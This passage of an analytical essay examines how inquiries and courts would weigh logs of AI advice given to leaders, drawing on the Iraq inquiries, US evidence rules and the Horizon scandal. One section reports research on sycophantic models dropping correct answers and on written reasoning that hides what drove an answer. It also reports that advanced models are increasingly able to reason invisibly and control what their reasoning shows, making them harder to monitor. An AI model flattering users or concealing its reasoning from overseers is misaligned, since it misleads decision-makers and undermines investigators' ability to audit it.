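Lawyers disagree about whether Rakoff was right. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and raise the case of a defendant who uses an AI translator to communicate with his lawyer. It would be harsh for him to lose the privilege, since he would have kept it with a human interpreter. The Northern District of New York Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the result, and its title summarizes the answer to the translator example. A translator carries someone's words to a lawyer, whereas Heppner was discussing his case with Claude.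 That distinction supports the outcome but not Rakoff's broad point about privacy policies, which would also apply to the defendant using the translator.

On Rakoff's reasoning, a president who asked a public chatbot whether he could lawfully sink the ship would have no lawyer–client privilege over the exchange. If his government's lawyers ran their own model, asked the question and reviewed the answer, they would have a much better claim to privilege. That claim might still fail in a criminal case. In 1998 a federal appeals court ruled that a White House lawyer could not use the privilege to keep evidence of possible crimes from a grand jury, because government lawyers serve the public as well as the president.

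### Will disclosure drive the advice off the record?

Kyle was open about using ChatGPT, and got headlines about podcasts in return. Other ministers could reasonably decide to say less about their own use, or to ask their frank questions on a private phone, as they might if they expected a committee to read their logs. The chats missing from the record will therefore tend to be the embarrassing ones.

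It is hard to know how often this happens, because successful concealment leaves little evidence. Researchers at University College London who interviewed British officials about freedom of information in the years after 2005 found little sign that it had made them stop writing things down, despite politicians' predictions that it would. Officials need written records to do their jobs. A prime minister consulting an AI alone on her phone needs them less, so the finding may not apply to her.

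A leader would have less reason to avoid the official system if it stored every exchange automatically and kept it confidential for some years, except from a court or a committee investigating a particular decision. The Presidential Records Act works roughly like this, but the administration still objected that later disclosure would discourage frank advice. Bates was unconvinced because presidents had worked under the Act for so long.

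Leaders may also overestimate how private the alternatives are. Heppner's chats were on devices in his house, and investigators got them with an ordinary search warrant. The chatbot's provider can also have a copy and its own reasons to release it. Anthropic's policy, as Rakoff described it, let the company disclose personal data in connection with disputes even without a subpoena. If the prime minister had consulted a commercial chatbot on similar terms and then blamed it for the sinking of the cable ship, the company could have defended itself by publishing her questions.

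## How an inquiry or a court would read the record

American and British troops invaded Iraq in 2003 and found none of the weapons stockpiles their governments had described. Inquiries in both countries then reviewed the advice leaders had received. Like those inquiries, anyone reading a log of AI advice after a disaster would have to work out from documents whether the leader was misled by it or got the advice she wanted.

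### What the Iraq inquiries looked for

Lord Butler, a former head of Britain's civil service, compared the secret assessments of the Joint Intelligence Committee with the dossier that Tony Blair's government published in September 2002. The dossier left out many of the committee's warnings about how thin the intelligence was. Butler concluded that readers may have believed there was "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was, according to PBS (2004). The dossier also claimed that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order, without explaining that this probably meant short-range battlefield weapons.

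Butler complained that decisions were made informally, which left ministers outside the inner circle with little on paper to question. That complaint is also relevant to AI advice. The Iraq inquiry's *Executive Summary* recounts that Blair agreed that a small group planning military operations would in future meet as a formal cabinet committee. That promise doesn't cover a prime minister who goes through her options alone with a chatbot.

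Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, led a much longer inquiry. In *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016), he said one question was whether it had been "right and necessary" to invade Iraq. He found that Blair's government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with "certainty that was not justified" (MPR News, *Iraq inquiry chief*, 2016).

His inquiry also published private notes from Blair to President George W. Bush. The note of 28 July 2002, eight months before the invasion, begins "I will be with you, whatever." It then sets out what Blair thought a coalition would need, including the authority of the United Nations. Blair had not agreed the note with his cabinet. The first line alone reads as a promise to go to war, but the whole note reads more like a promise with requests attached. Bush's replies stayed secret, so the public saw only Blair's side. An inquiry that obtained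 a leader's prompts without the AI's answers would also see only one side of the exchange.

The US Senate Intelligence Committee checked an official October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq against the reports it was based on. Kerr (2004), in *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, quotes its finding that the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by," those reports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, the committee blamed groupthink, saying analysts could not seriously consider that Iraq might have dismantled its weapons programmes. It also found that the public version of the estimate left out phrases like "we judge", which had marked statements as opinions.

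The committee found no evidence that politicians had pressured the analysts, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the change between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Investigators can rarely conclude more than that from a change in written advice. The committee did not finish its reports on leaders' public statements until 2008. FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel* quotes the committee's chairman, Jay Rockefeller, who said the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or nonexistent.

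### The same questions for a log

Between them, the inquiries asked what leaders knew, what they had asked for, who disagreed, and what changed before publication. The interaction log can help answer all four questions, some more than others.

| Question | Where the Iraq inquiries looked | Where to look in a log |
|---|---|---|
| What did the leader know? | Assessments that reached ministers | Documents the system retrieved, and answers she opened |
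| What did she ask? | Notes, letters and minutes | Prompts, earlier messages and hidden instructions |
| Who disagreed? | Analysts' dissents | Warnings, and answers the user discarded |
| What changed before publication? | Drafts of the dossier | The log set beside the briefing and the public statement |

A log is probably best on the second question, because it keeps the leader's exact words.

The record is least reliable as evidence of dissent. In 2002 experts at the US Department of Energy doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. Their doubts deserved weight because they knew how enrichment equipment worked and held to their view when other agencies disagreed. If a model answers "strike" five times and "wait" once, nobody has dissented. The "wait" answer may still contain a good argument, and an investigator should check it, but its existence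 mainly shows that the model's answers vary at random. And if a naval analyst tells a colleague in the corridor that the ship looks like a cable layer, the record won't include it.

Answering the last question requires comparing two documents. A log entry of "minelayer, 80 per cent" looks harmless until someone compares it with a briefing that describes the ship as laying mines.

### How a user can get the advice they want

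An aide who asks a model "Why should we sink the minelayer?" is assuming that the ship is laying mines. Investigators with the log can rewrite the question neutrally, run both versions many times and compare the answers. If the original question produces advice to strike in 15 per cent of answers, and "What is this ship doing, and how should we respond?" produces it in 4 per cent, the original wording made that advice nearly four times as likely. This wouldn't prove that the aide chose the wording to get that advice, because people who sincerely believe a ship is laying mines also write questions that assume it.

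A long conversation can have the same effect without a leading question. The earlier messages shape each new answer, so a guess that the user presented as fact in the third message can still influence the fortieth. Models also tend to agree with their users. Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that five chatbots often abandoned correct answers when a user merely questioned them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the model too flattering. Newer models may hold to correct answers better, but an inquiry can test the one the leader used. It can restart the stored conversation after the fifth, tenth and twentieth messages to find where the advice changed. It matters whether the change followed a new radar report or came after the user asked "Are you sure?" for the fourth time.

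The simplest way to get a preferred recommendation is to ask again. Most chatbots have a button that generates a new answer to the same prompt, and the new answer may recommend something different. Someone who wants a strike but is advised to wait can keep pressing the button until the system recommends a strike. The briefing can then truthfully state that the system recommended one, and nobody has altered any of its answers.

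### Running the stored prompt 200 times

In an invented example, investigators recover the log of an official who told the prime minister that the AI adviser recommended a strike. They find that the official generated six answers and kept one. They then run the stored prompt 200 times on the same model with the same settings, and 30 of the answers (15 per cent) recommend a strike.

Each answer has an 85 per cent chance of not recommending a strike. If the six answers are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

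1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 0.62

or about 62 per cent. The 200 runs only estimate the true rate, which could easily be anywhere from 10 to 20 per cent, so the chance could be anywhere from about 47 to 74 per cent. The formula also assumes that the official used the button. If the official typed "try again" into the same conversation, the model would have had its earlier answers in front of it, and the six would not be independent.

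So anyone who generated six answers had a good chance of getting at least one "strike" without tampering with the system or rigging the question. The calculation does show that the briefing was misleading, because it presented a strike as the system's view when the system recommends one in about one answer out of seven.

The record doesn't show why the official asked six times. The connection may have dropped, or the first answers may have been too long. The official may have been checking whether the advice was stable, which is good practice, although someone who does that ought to report the result. The order of the answers would help. If the official got five answers of "wait", then one of "strike", and stopped there, that looks like a search for that answer. If "strike" came second and the official generated four more, a search is less likely. The times matter too, because an official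 who asked again three seconds after receiving a page of analysis can't have judged it.

The choice of answer is also evidence of whether the official was looking for a strike, but it is weaker than it looks. If one answer in six was "strike", an official who picked blindly would keep it one time in six, while an official who was looking for it would keep it every time. The choice therefore favours the view that the official was looking for it by six to one. But an investigator who starts out thinking that one official in twenty would go looking for a strike should put the chance that this one did at only about 24 per cent after seeing the log. Few people pick blindly, however, and the official may have kept that answer because it was the best argued.

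A rerun can reveal a problem with the investigation. If all six logged answers had been "strike", a model that gives that answer 15 per cent of the time would produce that log about once in 88,000 attempts. The investigators would far more likely have failed to recreate the original conditions, perhaps because a hidden instruction was missing or the system had searched a web page that has since changed.

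If the company has withdrawn the model, the investigators have only the six answers. One "strike" in six is compatible with a true rate of anything from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent, so they can't tell whether the official kept a rare result or the system's usual advice. They also can't test how the wording of the question affected the answers, or restart the conversation. Running the prompt on a newer model would only show how the newer model answers. They can still establish what the official saw and passed on, which may be enough to criticise the briefing.

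### Why the written reasons may mislead

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The log may include this reasoning, but often it contains only a summary, because companies don't always show users the full text. The reasoning affects the answer, since the model processes its own text as it writes. But most of the model's computation is never put into words, and the written reasoning can leave out what mattered most. Investigators, who will be tempted to read it like the minutes of a meeting, could therefore misjudge why the model gave its answer.

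Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on a new question, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. An instruction in the navy's system to treat unidentified ships as hostile could similarly drive a recommendation without appearing in the reasons the system gave for it.

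Newer models may leave investigators with less to read. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. *Loss of Oversight* drew partly on 25 interviews with experts and considered how AI systems might become harder to audit, to monitor and to investigate after an incident. By December the institute was reporting, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues in November found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If that continues, each generation of AI advisers will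 probably leave a less informative record than the one before.

The institute also thinks that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning, so an inquiry shouldn't ignore it. Investigators can test the reasoning instead. For example, if it relies on the ship having stopped four times, they can delete that step, let the model continue from there and see whether it still recommends a strike. If it does, the stops probably mattered less than they appear to in the text. This test also requires the original model and access to its full reasoning.

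### Getting the log before an American jury

An inquiry can read whatever it obtains and decide how much weight to give it. Judges at the International Criminal Court have similar freedom, but an American trial judge must first decide whether the jury may see the log. A former president's immunity would usually end the case before that point, but an aide or a contractor could well face trial.

Whoever offers the log has to authenticate it, which means producing enough evidence that it is what they claim. The standard is low, and an engineer could probably meet it by explaining how the system stores its records. Proving who typed the question may be harder if several duty officers share an account.

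PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposes separating the direct output of software from digital recordings of what people did. An interaction log contains both. The prompt records a human act, so a court mainly needs to know that the copy is accurate. The AI's answer is software output, which can be wrong even if the log copies it perfectly. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), an American rule on authentication, blurs this difference because its test is whether a system "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines how federal courts have applied the rule since 2020, after critics complained that it confuses authenticity with reliability.

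A log is also easy to fake, since it is mostly plain text. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, has written a rule for AI forgeries but is holding it in reserve because few courts have met the problem. A party who alleges a forgery would have to produce some evidence of it, and the other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not genuine. The draft rule would cover a conversation that a chatbot had invented, but the ordinary rules would have to deal with one that somebody had edited by hand.

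The next obstacle is hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it asserts. Prosecutors can normally use a defendant's own words against her, so her prompts would be admissible. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, such as the answers she received. The usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, which a lawyer can't do with a program.

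Often it won't matter whether the AI's answer was true. If a prosecutor offers the sentence "This may be a cable ship" to show that an official had received a warning, the jurors only have to believe that the official read it, even if they don't trust the system.

Reliability becomes crucial when someone offers the advice as proof of the facts. A contractor might offer the system's assessment as evidence that the ship had behaved like a minelayer. If a human expert gave that opinion, Rule 702 would require the judge to check the expert's data and methods. Proposed Rule 707 would require the same check when a party offers AI output without an expert. The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposed rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine generated evidence challenges the federal rules*.

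The rule has since stalled. Some commenters saw no problem yet to solve, and most thought that "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to apply only to AI and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases. It decided not to publish the new version before consulting technology specialists at its autumn meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

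The draft's explanatory note still gives a good idea of what a careful judge would ask. It tells courts to consider which records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result unless tests show a low error rate. A navy might have such tests for recognising ships, but not for advice on whether to attack them. The note also suggests that an opponent could discredit AI evidence by pointing to inconsistent results. The answers that the official threw away in the invented log would serve that purpose well.

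Rule 707 wouldn't keep the 200 reruns out of evidence, because whoever ran them could testify as an expert and face questions about how they did it.

### England's presumption and the Horizon scandal

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summed up this presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

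Before 1999, prosecutors had to prove that the computer had been working. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, consulted on dropping that requirement, and the Post Office was in favour. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* reports that the Post Office's lawyers called the existing rule "somewhat onerous". The requirement ended as the Post Office was installing Horizon, a new accounting system, in its branches. Horizon showed shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Convictions had averaged six a year before Horizon and later rose by 766 per cent, according to Computer Weekly. In 2019 subpostmasters proved in the High Court that computer errors had caused shortfalls, and Parliament has since overturned hundreds of convictions.

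People disagree about how much of this to blame on the presumption. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, by a journalist who has followed the affair for years, notes that apparently nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. The government has attributed the injustice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, as DIGIT reported, and no rule about computers would prevent those. But the two explanations are compatible, because a defendant who has to show that a computer was faulty needs the list of known faults, which the Post Office and its supplier had.

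An aide accused of mishandling AI advice would be in a similar position. The developer of the cable ship system knew that it confused cable ships with minelayers, and the navy had the manual. If neither disclosed the flaw, a court might conclude that the aide had carelessly garbled sensible advice from a good system. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron raised the general problem in the House of Lords in March 2026, when she asked how people could challenge evidence without access to the system that produced it.

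The presumption that a computer was working properly fits language models badly in any case. Mason (2025) argues in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that it should apply only to kinds of instrument that courts already accept as generally trustworthy. A model that recommends waiting five times and striking once works as designed all six times, so the fact that it was working properly is no reason to believe any of the answers. At most, the presumption could support a claim that the log is a faithful copy. Even that claim deserves caution, because Horizon's errors were in what looked like a simple record of a branch's business.

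Some members of the House of Lords want to end the presumption. During the debate that Kidron spoke in, Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to abolish it, and Lord Arbuthnot pointed out that France and Germany are much stricter about computer evidence. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because she expected new court rules and guidance for prosecutors to deal with the problem. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee made in June, do not mention computer evidence.

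### An ignored warning or a followed recommendation

A single answer can contain evidence for both sides. Suppose the prime minister herself asked the AI adviser about the ship at 02:14. A minute later it replied that the ship was probably laying mines and recommended sinking it, but added that cable ships can look similar and that a radio call might settle which it was. At 02:17 she asked which missile would sink it fastest, and at 02:31 she gave the order.

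Her lawyer would read out the recommendation. It shows that she asked a sensible question, got a clear answer and acted on it, which supports her claim that she honestly took the ship for a minelayer. The prosecutor would read out the rest of the answer and point out that she had 16 minutes in which to make a radio call. A court might not convict her on that evidence if the law requires her to have been nearly certain that the people aboard were civilians, but it could if recklessness is enough. Her question about missiles fits both accounts. She may have been dismissing the doubt, or planning for a decision she had not yet made.

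Other records might settle whether an officer ignored the AI's warning. If the navy's radio log shows that she called the ship twice at 02:20 and got no reply, she did not ignore it, although the AI's log gives that impression.

Investigators should also find out how often the system gives such warnings, because after a disaster an otherwise forgettable warning can look like the most important sentence in the log. If the system attached the one about cable ships to 400 of its last 410 assessments, almost any user would have stopped noticing it, and the people who designed the system deserve some of the blame. If it did so only three times, the warning was a serious alarm.

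The same log can also excuse one person and incriminate another. If an aide had asked the AI the question and left its warning out of the briefing, the log would support the prime minister's claim that nobody told her, and would seriously harm the aide. It wouldn't show whether the prime minister had spent the previous year telling her staff to leave doubts out of their briefings.

A recommendation protects her only if she followed it. If telephone records show that she ordered a submarine into firing position at 01:50 and told its captain to expect the order to fire, she had probably made up her mind before she consulted the AI. Even if the log were complete and genuine, the advice in it would have had little to do with why the sailors died.
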